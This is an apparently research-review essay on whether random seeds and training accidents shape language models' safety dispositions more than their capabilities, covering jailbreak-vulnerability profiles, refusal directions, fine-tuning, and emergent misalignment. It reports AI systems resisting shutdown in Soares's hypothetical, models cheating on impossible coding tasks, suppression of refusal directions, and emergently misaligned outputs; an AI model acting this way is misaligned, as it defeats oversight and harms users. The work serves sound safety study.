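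McCoy and colleagues then used HANS, a test containing sentence pairs on which common shortcuts fail. One shortcut is to answer that the second sentence follows from the first whenever it uses only words from the first. This fails when the subject and object are swapped. For example, "the doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply "the lawyer visited the doctor". On such pairs, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%, while guessing would score 50%. Luck in the choice of pairs cannot explain this range, because even with just 100 independent pairs of this kind, luck would have produced a range of only about 25 points.

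The runs differed widely on only one of the six main categories in HANS and were reasonably consistent on the other five. The seed mattered where the training data did not determine whether the model would use word order or only the words themselves.

*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a follow-up by Juneja and colleagues. They found that the runs that handled word order and the runs that used the shortcut had ended up in separate basins of the loss landscape, even though all of them were fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights. A basin is a region of weight settings with low loss. Moving between two models in the same basin barely raises the loss, but moving to another basin means passing through settings where the loss is higher.

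These results support the premise about seeds, but they don't directly support the conclusion about dispositions. HANS questions have right answers, so HANS measures a capability as defined here. One could argue that the shortcut is a tendency and that the model could have used word order, but nobody can test this by telling the classifier to use it, because the classifier doesn't take instructions. On the simplest reading, one capability varied greatly between seeds in the BERT runs, while another hardly varied.

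The experiment therefore suggests that both capabilities and dispositions vary across seeds when training does not determine them. Safety tests may show more variation than capability tests simply because they are less like the training data. Exams often resemble material the model was trained on, while people design jailbreaks to be unlike anything in the safety data. A fair comparison would use capability tests that differ from the training data as much as the safety tests do.

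### Path dependence

Underspecification alone does not make seeds matter, because training may still end at the same one of many equally good solutions in every run. McCoy and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which 100 networks of each of six types were trained on data that fitted two rules equally well. Some types learned the same rule in every run, while in others some runs strongly favoured one rule and some the other.

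The argument also relies on path dependence, the degree to which the final model depends on accidents of training. Suppose one run happens to learn first to refuse whenever certain words appear. Once this rule gets the training examples right, little error remains, so there is little pressure to learn a rule based on harm. Another run that encounters a few harder examples early may learn the rule based on harm first and keep it.

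Training can also erase such accidents. Some networks first memorise their training examples and later switch, sometimes suddenly, to a general rule. This is called grokking. If every run eventually makes the same switch, it doesn't matter what each had learned before.

Path dependence includes variation between seeds, but also how much small changes in the training setup matter, whether a test halfway through training predicts the final model's behaviour, and whether early interventions last. These don't always occur together. For example, if a disposition depends mainly on the last few thousand examples, it may vary widely between seeds, but a test halfway through won't predict it. Training methods probably also differ in how path-dependent they are. Reinforcement learning, for instance, has produced agents whose learned goal depends on the seed.

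Seeds may, however, matter little for values. Quintin Pope, in *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, argues that current models get their values much more from their training data than from their architecture or training settings. He expects that changing the optimiser (the algorithm that updates the weights) would barely change how nice a language model is. If he is right, changing only the seed should matter even less. But he is giving an expectation, not a measurement, and average niceness could stay the same even if the seed changed which prompts a model fails on.

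### Whether capabilities generalise further than alignment

The premise about competence also supports the better-known claim that capabilities generalise further than alignment. Nate Soares (2022) predicts that some AI system will eventually become very capable in situations far unlike those in its training, and that its good behaviour will not carry over. He calls this a "sharp left turn".

Soares argues that many kinds of training lead to good reasoning because they all teach the same lessons about thinking accurately and usefully. In his view, those lessons leave open what the system uses its reasoning for, and nothing pushes it as strongly towards the goals its developers prefer.

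He illustrates this with a fictional developer called OpenMind, which trains systems in video games to let certain characters remove them from play, to avoid strip-mining and to answer moral questions correctly. It also trains them out of convincing themselves that bad situations are unlikely. After the leap in ability, the training against wishful thinking still works, because accurate beliefs help with any goal. But the systems no longer accept shutdown, because they can achieve almost any goal more fully if they stay switched on.

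A further argument is that a capable model tends to correct its own errors of competence. If it has picked up the false idea that most logarithms begin with the digit 2, its calculations will be inconsistent when it designs a bridge, and it will look for the mistake and fix it. But if it has learned to make people dependent on it because raters accidentally rewarded this, nothing fails when it acts on that tendency. The model may notice the tendency, but it will judge it by values that came from the same flawed training.

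Soares also draws on human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who passed on their genes, but it gave them a taste for food and sex rather than a wish to have as many descendants as possible. When people became clever enough to pursue those tastes in new ways, they invented condoms, which let them have sex without having children.

Pope rejects this comparison. Each person learns throughout life, so people today learned their behaviour in the modern environment rather than the ancestral one. Ancestral and modern humans are therefore more like two models trained on different data. Pope attributes the sudden rise in human abilities to culture, which allowed people to pass on what they had learned. He estimates that a brain makes over a billion learning updates in a generation, and before culture almost all of them were lost at death. AI developers don't discard learning in this way,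 so he sees no reason to expect the same jump in AI.

If Pope is right, evolution is not evidence for the sharp left turn. His objection doesn't affect the argument about self-correcting errors, which doesn't depend on evolution. As a separate reason for optimism, Pope lists eight alignment techniques and eleven recent advances in capabilities and expects no catastrophic interference between any pair, although he recommends testing this.

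Beren Millidge argues the reverse of Soares's claim in the essay *Alignment likely generalizes further than capabilities*. It is usually easier to know what one wants than how to get it. Most people don't know how to engineer a plague, but they firmly oppose anyone doing so. A model that has learned human preferences could likewise apply them to plans that neither it nor its trainers can yet carry out.

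Millidge and Soares disagree less than they seem to. Millidge shows that a robust motivation, once learned, can guide behaviour in many situations, while Soares doubts that the motivation will be robust. Its robustness may depend on whether the system keeps learning on its own by generating ideas, selecting the good ones and building on them. Such a system will discover options that its trainers never considered, and a preference that was once clear may then become ambiguous. Millidge's optimism is easier to defend if people stay closely involved and clarify what they want at each step.

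### Two experiments at OpenAI

Two OpenAI studies from 2026 tested how far alignment training generalises in current models. *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* examined the effect of adding documents between pretraining and reinforcement learning. It compared three versions of a model about the size of o4-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller reasoning models. One version was trained on 230,000 documents about AI systems that behave well, another was trained on the same number about AI systems that behave badly, and the third skipped this step. All three then had the same kind of training in mathematics, coding and reasoning, with no safety training.

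The three versions did not differ significantly on science and competitive programming tests. On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the version trained on documents about good behaviour did best and the one trained on documents about bad behaviour did worst, as expected. The effect faded on less similar tests. On five of seven chat tests, these two versions scored about the same, and on one of the other two, the version trained on bad behaviour did better. On tests in which the model acts as an agent, such as those that check whether it tries to cheat on impossible coding tasks, the three versions' average scores did not differ significantly.

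Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026), found much wider generalisation. They replaced 5% of the data in a reinforcement-learning run with conversations in which the model was rewarded for traits such as truthfulness and willingness to accept correction. The resulting model outscored a baseline model, which had the same amount of training without these conversations, on 44 of 53 other tests of alignment and benefit to users. Its average score across all 53 was 9.1 points higher. It did statistically significantly better on 30 tests and worse on three.

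In another run, the added conversations were all about health. That model did better than the baseline on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health. On impossible coding tasks, its score for not cheating rose from 0.14 to 0.40. Part of the general improvement came with more refusals. The model trained on all the traits refused 23.9% of the prompts in the alignment tests, compared with 13.2% for the baseline. But on the prompts that both models answered, the trained model still did better on 19 of 20 tests.

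Differences between the studies could explain the contrast. The first had models read stories about other AI systems and then trained them on unrelated tasks, which may have weakened the effect. The second rewarded the model's own behaviour throughout training. When Jagadeesh and colleagues kept the conversations but rewarded general helpfulness instead of beneficial behaviour, they found no significant improvement on any of ten representative tests. The reward therefore seems to have mattered more than the conversations.

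Neither study measures seed variance. OpenAI trained one model for each condition, so its odd result, that training on documents about bad behaviour improved behaviour on one test, could be due to the documents or to chance in that run. The error bars in the second study cover variation between samples, not between training runs. If the baseline run had scored badly by chance, every comparison with it would overstate the improvement. This is less likely because the model rewarded for general helpfulness, which was trained in a separate run, scored about the same as the baseline.

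The same uncertainty applies to capabilities. Jagadeesh and colleagues report that the model trained on beneficial traits also scored 7.1 percentage points higher on SWE-Bench Pro, a software engineering test, with a p-value below one in a billion. This is strong evidence that the two finished models differ in skill, but it doesn't show that the new data caused the difference, because two runs on identical data might also differ.

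### Generalising and reproducing

Generalising and reproducing are separate properties. A behaviour generalises if it carries over from training to new situations, and it reproduces if training with other seeds leads to the same behaviour. In the table, the BERT result is real and the other three examples are invented.

| | Runs agree | Runs differ |
|---|---|---|
| Intended behaviour carries over to new situations | Every run refuses burglary requests, even in languages absent from the safety data | Every run refuses these requests, but some explain why at length and others don't |
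| Intended behaviour fails in some new situations | Raters rewarded agreement, so every run endorses users' false beliefs | On sentences with subject and object swapped, the BERT runs of McCoy and colleagues score anywhere from 0% to 66% |

The flattering models are difficult for seed studies because they are all wrong in the same way. Retraining with a new seed gives the same answer, which may create false confidence.

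A short calculation shows how the two properties are related. For a given kind of request, let *t* be the refusal rate the developer intends, $p_s$ the rate of run *s*, and $\bar p$ the average rate over all seeds. The average squared distance from the intended rate is

$$\mathbb{E}_s[(p_s-t)^2] = (\bar p-t)^2 + \operatorname{Var}_s(p_s).$$

The left side measures how badly the intended behaviour fails for these requests. The first term on the right is the error that the runs share, and the second is the seed variance. If the intended refusal rate is 100% and every run refuses 60% of the time, the total is 0.16 and the seed variance is zero. If half the runs always refuse and the other half refuse 20% of the time, the average is still 60%, but the seed variance is 0.16 and the total is 0.32.

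Seed variance therefore gives a lower bound on the failure but not an upper bound. If runs differ widely on a request that has one right response, some of them must be wrong. Runs that all agree may all be right or all be wrong, and we can only find out which by comparing their responses with the intended behaviour.

A seed study could still test part of the reasoning behind the claim that capabilities generalise further. Researchers would need to give the models from each run both capability and disposition tests, equally far from the training data. If dispositions varied much more than capabilities, this would support the idea that training fixes competence but not disposition. If both varied little, accidents of training would probably not determine a model's dispositions, but the data could still have given every model the same wrong disposition.

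Even then, the result would be only weak evidence about the sharp left turn. Soares expects systems with many different goals to resist shutdown for the same reason, so close agreement between runs on a shutdown test would be compatible with his account. He also expects models to improve on various measures of alignment before the leap in ability, and does not find this reassuring. Seed studies of models from before that leap can test his premise that training leaves goals open, but not his prediction of what happens afterwards.

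## Refusal across retrained models

Pretraining a model several times is expensive, so most studies of refusal across seeds repeat only the last stages of training. Chang and colleagues also varied the pretraining run. They started from DataDecide, a public collection with three one-billion-parameter base models for each of 25 data recipes. A recipe is a pretraining corpus and the choices that shaped it, such as which web pages to filter out. The three runs of a recipe differ only in the seed.

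Each of the 75 base models then went through the same safety post-training twice, once with each of two seeds, which gave 150 models. The post-training consisted of supervised fine-tuning and preference training. Chang and colleagues left out the reinforcement-learning stages of the procedure they copied because those stages add no safety data.

### From 20 answers to a corrected correlation

Every model answered each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times. Let $v_{ai}$ be the share of model *a*'s coherent answers to prompt *i* that are not refusals. The 3,212 shares form the model's vulnerability profile. To compare models *a* and *b*, Chang and colleagues compute the ordinary (Pearson) correlation of their profiles:

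$$r_{ab} = \frac{\sum_i (v_{ai}-\bar v_a)(v_{bi}-\bar v_b)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (v_{ai}-\bar v_a)^2 \sum_i (v_{bi}-\bar v_b)^2}}.$$

This number would fall short of 1 even for two identical models, because 20 answers only estimate a rate.

To correct for this, the researchers first measure how well each model's profile agrees with itself. They split the 20 answers into odd-numbered and even-numbered ones, build a profile from each half and correlate the two. Call the result *h*. Each half has only ten answers, so *h* understates the reliability of the full profile, which the Spearman–Brown formula estimates as

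$$\rho = \frac{2h}{1+h}.$$

The corrected correlation is then $r_{ab}/\sqrt{\rho_a\rho_b}$. In twelve models made with the recipe that the study examines most closely, ρ ranged from 0.935 to 0.953. Models built on the same base model had an average raw correlation of 0.930, and dividing by about 0.945 gives 0.984.

One check supports the correction. Chang and colleagues post-trained those twelve models again from the same base models with the same post-training seeds, changing only how the software divided the work among processors. The old and new versions should behave almost identically, and the correction raised their correlation from 0.945 to 0.9999.

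### Which prompts a model fails on

Two models that differ only in post-training seed have a corrected correlation of 0.984, averaged over the data recipes. The correlation falls to 0.811 when the pretraining seed differs, and to 0.779 when the data recipe differs too. The three correlations ranked in the same order in all 25 recipes. Changing the base model lowers the correlation about five times as much as changing the recipe.

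Data may still matter more than this comparison shows. The 25 recipes come from only five families of source data, and some are differently filtered versions of the same corpus. Corpora with less in common might produce profiles whose agreement is below 0.779.

Part of the 0.811 correlation comes from features that any two models would share, since almost every model refuses the plainest requests and complies with the strongest jailbreaks. Chang and colleagues could separate these features in 1,212 of the prompts, because each one combines one of 300 harmful requests with one of 91 jailbreak templates. They estimated how hard each request and each template was for a given model and subtracted both estimates. The gap between the two correlations (same base model versus new pretraining seed) then grew from 0.210 to 0.525. So the runs differ most in how they respond to particular combinations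 of request and template.

Even so, a prompt that makes one run fail usually makes another fail too. The researchers took the tenth of prompts on which a model failed most often and divided a second model's failure rate on them by the first model's. The ratio was 0.994 when the second model had the same base, 0.931 when it came from a new pretraining run and 0.919 when it came from a different recipe.

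The ranking of weaknesses is much less stable. The most successful of the 91 templates was the same in 67% of pairs with different post-training seeds, but in only 27% of pairs with different pretraining seeds. When a model failed on a prompt at least nine times in ten, a model with the same base also did so in 75.0% of cases, and a model from a new pretraining run did so in 60.9%. Much of the disagreement between models with the same base probably comes from the nine-in-ten cut-off, since their full profiles are nearly identical.

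The profile is distinctive enough to identify the pretraining run. Chang and colleagues took one model from each of the 75 runs as a reference and matched the other model from each run to the reference with the most similar profile. All 75 matches were correct. With only 50 randomly chosen prompts, 98% were correct on average. When the references didn't include a base model, the method identified its data recipe in 24 of 50 cases.

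The gap between the two correlations also appeared in smaller models. It was 0.204 at 150 million parameters and 0.211 at 300 million, compared with 0.171 at one billion using the same recipe. It hardly changed when the researchers replaced the safety examples in supervised fine-tuning with examples from other public collections. Nobody has tested whether it persists in models the size of commercial assistants.

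Labelling errors may also make two models built on the same base look more alike than they are. WildGuard, the model used to label the answers, often labelled refusals as compliance. Its labels gave an average non-refusal rate of 52.8%, while a correction based on human labels gave 27.8%. Two models with the same base write very similar answers, so WildGuard may make the same errors on both.

Two members of the team therefore labelled 1,200 answers from four models by hand, without knowing which model had written which answer. On these labels, models with the same base had an average correlation of 0.635, and models from different runs had one of 0.479, a difference of 0.156 (95% interval 0.036 to 0.294). Both correlations are low because they rest on three answers per prompt and aren't corrected for noise. The judge's labels for the same answers gave a difference of 0.203. One of the labellers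 had registered the study's predictions in advance, but the other's labels alone also gave a difference of 0.124. So the judge didn't create the effect, though it may have enlarged it.

### How often a model fails

Chang and colleagues attribute 49% of the variance between models in the average rate of non-refusal to the data recipe (95% interval 12% to 70%), 32% to the pretraining run within a recipe (16% to 59%) and 19% to the post-training seed (11% to 37%). The intervals are wide enough that the pretraining run could contribute more than the recipe.

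These results are compatible with the profile correlations because a correlation ignores the average. In the formula above, each model's average is subtracted before anything else happens. An invented example with three prompts shows the effect:

| Model (invented) | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Average | Correlation with A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 40% | 70% | 40% | 1 |
| B | 20% | 50% | 80% | 50% | 1 |
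| C | 70% | 40% | 10% | 40% | −1 |

B has the same pattern of weaknesses as A but fails more often, while C fails exactly as often as A but on the opposite prompts. The effect of changing the data recipe can partly resemble the change from A to B. A new pretraining run can change which prompts a model fails on, as with C, though far less drastically.

The difference is clearest for the post-training seed, which hardly affects which prompts a model fails on but substantially affects how often it fails. Chang and colleagues report that a single model's average failure rate typically lies 3.44 percentage points from the average for its recipe. Combined with the variance shares, this implies a standard deviation of about 2.7 points between pretraining runs and 2.1 points between post-training seeds. Sampling noise adds at most 0.2 points, because each average covers more than 64,000 answers.

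The data recipes' averages have a standard deviation of 3.5 points, about the same as the 3.44-point error from testing a single model. As a result, comparisons of two recipes using one model each ranked them in the wrong order in 23.4% of cases, judged against the average of all six models per recipe. Training three base models per recipe, each with one post-training seed, would reduce the error to 1.99 points.

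### Pretraining again from the same seed

If the seed determined a model's weaknesses, pretraining again from the same seed should reproduce them. Chang and colleagues tested this by pretraining one of the released base models again twice. Both reruns started from the same weights, used the same data order, and were followed by the usual post-training.

The weaknesses mostly did not come back. The three runs from one seed had an average corrected correlation of 0.844 with each other. That is much closer to the 0.814 for different seeds of this recipe than to the 0.985 for models that share a base. On harmless prompts, where the profile records needless refusals, the runs from one seed agreed even less than runs from different seeds:

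| Prompts | Same base model, new post-training seed | New pretraining run, same seed | New pretraining run, new seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 0.985 | 0.844 | 0.814 |
| Plain harmful requests | 0.990 | 0.899 | 0.890 |
| Harmless requests | 0.988 | 0.819 | 0.851 |

Runs with identical starts can end so far apart because of tiny differences in how the processors round their sums. In a separate test with three short runs from one seed, nearly all blocks of weights differed by a few parts in a million after the first training step. After 100 steps, the difference was about 2%. By the end of a full rerun, the distance between its weights and the original's was 94% of the distance between two runs with different seeds.

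Chang and colleagues also trained one base model that shared only its initial weights with a given released run, and another that shared only its data order. Neither kind of sharing made the profiles detectably more alike. The correlation was 0.822 in both cases, compared with 0.823 for runs that shared neither.

The drop from 0.984 to 0.811 should therefore be described as an effect of the particular run, not of the seed. A developer who saves the seed but loses the weights may not get the same weaknesses by retraining with it.

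In post-training, by contrast, repeating the run from the same base model with the same seed gave a corrected correlation of 0.9999, while a new seed gave 0.984. Here the order of the examples had a small effect of its own, and rounding had almost none, probably because post-training is much shorter.

The same-seed evidence is seriously limited because both reruns copy the same base model. The published intervals account for uncertainty from the choice of prompts but not from the choice of base model, and another base model might be easier or harder to reproduce.

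### Refusal inside the models

Chang and colleagues tested whether runs that refuse different prompts also refuse in different ways internally. For each model, they computed a refusal direction, a pattern in the model's internal activity, by subtracting its average activity on harmless instructions from its average on harmful ones. A prompt's projection measures how strongly that pattern appears when the model reads the prompt.

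The comparison covered twelve models, built from three base models with four post-training seeds each. Among models that shared a base model, the refusal directions were almost parallel, with an average cosine of 0.947 (1 means parallel and 0 means at right angles). Between base models, the average was −0.021. Models with different bases could still refuse by the same means, because each may arrange its internal activity in its own way, much as two maps may use different grids for the same city.

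The researchers therefore fitted a rotation that lined up one run's activity with another's on the same instructions, and tested the directions by suppressing them. Suppressing a model's own direction raised its non-refusal rate on plain harmful requests from 26% to 94% on average. Suppressing another run's direction did almost nothing until the researchers rotated it, after which it had about 90% of the effect of suppressing the model's own.

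This makes it likely that the runs refuse in similar ways. But for one of the base models, the rotation seems to have relied on formatting tokens that every prompt contains. The effect also didn't depend on how closely the rotated direction matched the model's own, so Chang and colleagues don't claim that the two directions are the same.

The runs do differ in how strongly particular prompts activate refusal. In a second experiment, the researchers adjusted one model's projection on every prompt to match that of a model from another run. This made the first model's profile more like the second's, closing 48% of the gap between the correlation for different runs and the correlation for a shared base. When they assigned the same values to the wrong prompts, the profiles became less alike. About half of the disagreement between runs is therefore associated with differences in how strongly each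 prompt activates refusal.

It remains unclear why a prompt activates refusal in one run and not in another. The second run may fail to recognise the disguised request as harmful. Chang and colleagues tried to measure recognition separately with a harm direction, but in 71 of the 75 runs projections onto it depended almost entirely on the last token of the instruction, so they stopped using it for comparison. Some of the variation in their profiles may therefore reflect differences in how well the runs recognise harmful requests.

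### What the study can say about competence

None of the profiles above measures competence. The harmless prompts don't control for it, because the study scores only whether a model refuses them, and refusing too readily is a disposition.

Chang and colleagues tested the competence of all 75 base models to check that their reruns were normal. Average scores on ten standard benchmarks had a standard deviation of 0.58 percentage points between pretraining seeds of the same recipe. The average refusal rate of models built on the same 75 bases varied by about 2.7 points between pretraining runs, nearly five times as much. If the judge's false alarms inflate that spread in proportion to the rate, the true figure is about 1.4 points, still two and a half times the benchmark spread. In log-odds, the refusal spread is between three and five times the benchmark spread.

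This is some evidence that refusal rates vary more than competence, but the comparison isn't fair. The researchers measured competence before post-training and refusal after it. They also averaged competence over ten different benchmarks, so chance highs and lows in a run's scores can cancel out, while the refusal prompts all test much the same behaviour. The jailbreaks are also probably less like the training data than the benchmarks are, which alone could make refusal look less stable.

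Without a capability profile for these models, nobody can say whether two pretraining runs agree more or less closely on individual exam questions than on jailbreaks, where the figure is 0.811. Van der Wal and colleagues found only moderate agreement on individual answers between small base models, so agreement on exam questions could turn out no higher than on jailbreaks. Having all 150 models answer an exam 20 times and applying the same noise correction could settle this for these models.

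Chang and colleagues cite earlier work by Zhong and colleagues, who studied several pretraining runs of BERT and several fine-tuned copies of each. A new fine-tuning seed changed the models' task predictions more than a new pretraining seed did, whereas for refusal the pretraining run matters far more. This may be because capabilities depend less than refusal on accidents of pretraining. It may also be because fine-tuning BERT usually adds an output layer with random initial weights, while the post-training seed of Chang and colleagues only reorders the examples. Chang and colleagues also cite studies in which measures of social bias in BERT did shift with the pretraining seed.

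### Fine-tuning on harmless data

Many users fine-tune a finished model on their own data, which can weaken its refusals even if the data contain nothing harmful. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, tested how much this effect depends on the seed. They fine-tuned two open models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, on two general instruction datasets, Dolly and Alpaca. They trained each combination with five seeds and saved a version after each of five passes through the data. A model's harmfulness score was the share of 440 unsafe requests it fulfilled.

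Fine-tuning made the models substantially more harmful in every case, but the harmfulness score depended on the seed. In the most extreme case, Llama after four passes through the Dolly dataset, the score was 0.73 with one seed and 0.82 with another.

The 9-point gap probably overstates the effect of the seed. The researchers appear to have measured it at temperature 0.7, where a model's answers vary from one attempt to the next, and Fraser and colleagues note that this variation adds to the variation from training. If all prompts were equally hard, the highest and lowest scores among five identical models with a true score of 0.78 would typically differ by 4 or 5 points on a test of 440 prompts. The study made 20 such comparisons at this temperature, and the largest gap from chance alone would be around 7 or 8 points. Assuming equal difficulty exaggerates the noise somewhat, but chance variation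 in the answers could still account for much of the gap.

They also ran every model at temperature 0 and still found some variation, all of which they attribute to the seed. This test isolates the seed's effect better, although rounding in the processors can also change answers at temperature 0.

When Fraser and colleagues replaced the answers in the datasets with ones Llama had generated, fine-tuning produced much lower harmfulness scores. This fits Chang and colleagues' finding that average refusal depends on both the data and chance variation in training.

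Fraser and colleagues measured harmfulness and, for hate speech, how toxic the answers were. Their methods include no capability test, so the study shows variation in safety behavior but not whether capabilities varied less. Scores on a 440-question capability exam, answered at the same temperature, might have varied as much.

### Equal scores before preference training

In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) measured both refusal and competence on the same models. Their main comparison varied the training data instead of the seed. They took a one-billion-parameter model pretrained on 49 billion tokens and continued its pretraining in six branches. Each branch received 500 million more tokens from a different kind of source, so only about the last 1% of pretraining differed. One branch used ordinary web text and another used safety text, which contained harmful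 scenarios, unsafe draft answers and critiques of those drafts.

All branches then had the same supervised fine-tuning, which included safety examples. Afterward, the web branch refused 89.5% of harmful requests and the safety branch 88.2%, and their competence scores were also close. The branches then had the same preference training, on data that rewarded general helpfulness, and refusals fell as a side effect. The refusal rate fell by 32.2 percentage points in the web branch and 24.0 in the safety branch.

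The order of the data also mattered. In another test, two branches were trained on the same safety text and web text in opposite orders. Refusal of plainly harmful requests fell by 2.6 points in the branch trained on the safety text last and by 12.7 points in the branch trained on it first.

Two models can therefore score alike and still respond differently to the next stage of training. This is path dependence, but it isn't evidence of seed variance, because these branches differed in their data. Random variation in pretraining might leave similar hidden differences. That would help explain why Chang and colleagues' runs had different weaknesses after identical post-training, but no one has tested this explanation.

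The effect shrank from 9.1 points to about 0.5 when Lu and colleagues added the same amount of text to a model that had already seen 4 trillion tokens. The safety branch also refused more harmless requests, and a classifier detected at most a weak difference in how harmful the two branches' answers were. The lasting effect was a general readiness to refuse rather than better judgement about harm.

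The seed comparison comes from the repetitions. Lu and colleagues ran post-training with three seeds and report the spread for both refusal and competence. In one experiment they used reinforcement learning to teach the models to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers:

| Branch and training | Refusal lost (standard deviation) | Competence score (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Web, divisor task | 16.9 (2.8) | 59.4 (0.2) |
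| Safety, divisor task | 6.1 (3.3) | 58.7 (0.5) |
| Web, preference training | 32.2 (0.8) | 41.1 (0.1) |
| Safety, preference training | 24.0 (0.1) | 40.2 (0.2) |

In the divisor task, the loss of refusal varied between seeds far more than accuracy did. For the web branch, the standard deviation in accuracy was less than one problem on the 400-problem test. At first sight, this is what we would expect if training fixed capabilities more tightly than dispositions.

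But the training rewarded correct divisors and never rewarded refusal. That may explain the contrast, and an unrewarded skill might have varied just as much as refusal. The preference-training rows come closer to a fair comparison, because the competence score there averages four general exams that this training did not target either. In those rows, refusal varied more than competence in the web branch and less in the safety branch.

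Three seeds are too few to decide between these readings. By the usual F-test, two standard deviations differ significantly only if one is more than six times the other. The two divisor rows pass that threshold, but on a second arithmetic task the standard deviation for refusal was only twice that for accuracy in both branches. One of the four exams behind the competence score adds little information, since the models scored about 25% on it, roughly what guessing would give.

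## Emergent misalignment and honesty across fine-tuning seeds

Developers train refusal directly, whereas emergent misalignment appears on questions unrelated to the fine-tuning data, so those data should constrain it much less. If dispositions vary where training doesn't constrain them, emergent misalignment should vary a lot between seeds. Several groups have fine-tuned the same model with more than one seed, but they mostly don't report general capability scores for each run, so their results are mainly evidence about how much dispositions vary, not how much capabilities do.

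### The original experiment

Betley and colleagues reported emergent misalignment in 2025, in a paper that later appeared in *Nature*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, a large OpenAI model, on examples in which an assistant answered coding requests with insecure code and did not warn the user. In conversations unrelated to code, the fine-tuned model praised Nazis, gave dangerous medical advice and lied about facts.

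*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment's two control datasets. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure code but had the user request it for a legitimate purpose. Neither dataset made models broadly misaligned on the original tests. Betley and colleagues suggested that the second is harmless because the assistant's answers no longer imply bad intentions.

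The size of the effect depends heavily on the questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that about 20% of answers were misaligned on eight questions that Betley and colleagues had picked afterwards for their interesting results, but only 6% on 48 questions they had chosen in advance. These averages don't show how much results varied between seeds. Schreiber and Goldstein list reliability across seeds among the issues the original study left open.

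They also repeated the GPT-4o experiment. On the same eight questions, 7.5% of answers were misaligned, compared with 0.2% for a model trained on secure code. The effect is clearly real but much smaller than the original 20%. Chance in the training run may explain part of the difference, but so may the judge or other details of the setup.

### Two seeds for each of twelve models

Schreiber and Goldstein then fine-tuned 12 open models from four families, ranging from 4 billion to 671 billion parameters. They trained each model on insecure code and, separately, on secure code, using two seeds (100 and 200). All runs used adapters and made one pass through 5,400 examples.

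The misalignment test consists of 240 unfinished sentences on subjects such as deception, power and self-preservation. One begins "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". A model trained on secure code wrote that it would end the friendship, while the same model trained on insecure code described threatening the person with a gun. Each model completed every sentence three times, and a judge scored the completions from 0 to 10, where 10 is fully aligned.

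The effect Δ is the average score after training on secure code minus the average score after training on insecure code. The secure-code score serves as the baseline because any fine-tuning can make a model somewhat less aligned. But each Δ then depends on two fine-tuned models, and random variation in either will change it.

Schreiber and Goldstein count a model as emergently misaligned on a seed if Δ is positive and significant at the 5% level. Two of the 12 models met this standard on both seeds, and three met it on only one. They count six unaffected models in the text, but one table groups seven together. The seventh is Llama-3.1-8B, which showed no effect on seed 100 and has no alignment result for seed 200.

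The table shows the five affected models and one that Schreiber and Goldstein count as unaffected. The gap column is reconstructed from their p-values.

| Model | Δ, seed 100 | Δ, seed 200 | Gap between seeds, in standard errors | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 3.06 (p < .001) | 4.42 (p < .001) | at least 0.8 | Both seeds |
| Qwen3-235B | 1.02 (p < .001) | 1.21 (p < .001) | at least 0.4 | Both seeds |
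| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.99 (p = .051) | 2.06 (p < .001) | 1.3 to 2.1 | One seed |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 1.34 (p = .205) | 2.29 (p = .010) | 0.7 | One seed |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 0.34 (p = .192) | 1.00 (p < .001) | 1.6 to 2.5 | One seed |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 0.33 (p = .057) | −0.37 (p = .038) | 2.8 | Unaffected |

### How much of the disagreement comes from the threshold

Llama-3.1-70B is the clearest example of the problem. Its p-value on seed 100 was .051, just above the .05 threshold, so a slightly different sample of completions could have moved the model into the group misaligned on both seeds.

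A better test compares the two effects with each other instead of comparing each with zero. A p-value of .205 means that the effect is about 1.27 times its standard error, so for DeepSeek-V3.1-Base on seed 100 the standard error is about 1.34/1.27, or 1.06. On seed 200 it is about 0.89. The gap between the seeds, in standard errors, is

$$z = \frac{\Delta_{200}-\Delta_{100}}{\sqrt{SE_{100}^2+SE_{200}^2}} = \frac{0.95}{1.38} \approx 0.7.$$

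Two runs with the same true effect would often differ by this much. If that effect were 1.9 points, the precision-weighted average of the two results, the test would be significant on exactly one seed about half the time, so we should expect the label "one seed only" from a moderate effect and a noisy test.

The noise for DeepSeek-V3.1-Base is surprisingly large. On a scale from 0 to 10, a comparison of two sets of 720 completions has a standard error of at most about 0.26, so far fewer completions must have counted. Schreiber and Goldstein excluded completions marked as code, and this base model may have written a lot of code after being trained on it.

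Seeds can also differ in ways the labels don't reflect. DeepSeek-V3.1 counts as consistent because both of its effects are far enough from zero, yet they differ by 1.36 points, more than those of any model in the one-seed group. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct counts as unaffected, but it shows the clearest sign of a seed effect among the models whose gap between seeds can be calculated exactly from the p-values. Training on insecure code made it slightly worse on one seed and slightly better on the other, a gap of 2.8 standard errors. With 11 models to compare, at least one gap that large would occur by chance about 5% of the time.

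The seven models with exact p-values for both seeds show little evidence of seed variance beyond measurement noise. If seeds had no effect, the squares of the seven gaps would add up to about 7. They add up to 11.6, a total that chance alone would reach about one time in nine, and Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct accounts for 7.9 of it. However, only one of the five affected models is among the seven, and seeds may matter more where the effect is large.

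Seed 200 gave the larger effect in all five affected models. This could be a coincidence, since the same seed would give the larger effect in all five by chance one time in 16. But if the seed fixed the order of the examples, all of the models may have been trained on the same order under seed 200, and that order may have produced a slightly larger effect. The models would then not be independent tests of how much seeds matter.

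### When misalignment appears during training

Schreiber and Goldstein also tested about eight saved versions from each run. For Qwen3-235B, the last version whose effect was not significant came at step 24 with seed 100 and step 12 with seed 200, out of about 40 steps. By then the seed 100 run had learned 96.6% of the insecure-coding task and the seed 200 run had learned 75.1%. For DeepSeek-V3.1, it came at step 8 with both seeds, when the two runs had learned 93.3% and 100% of the task.

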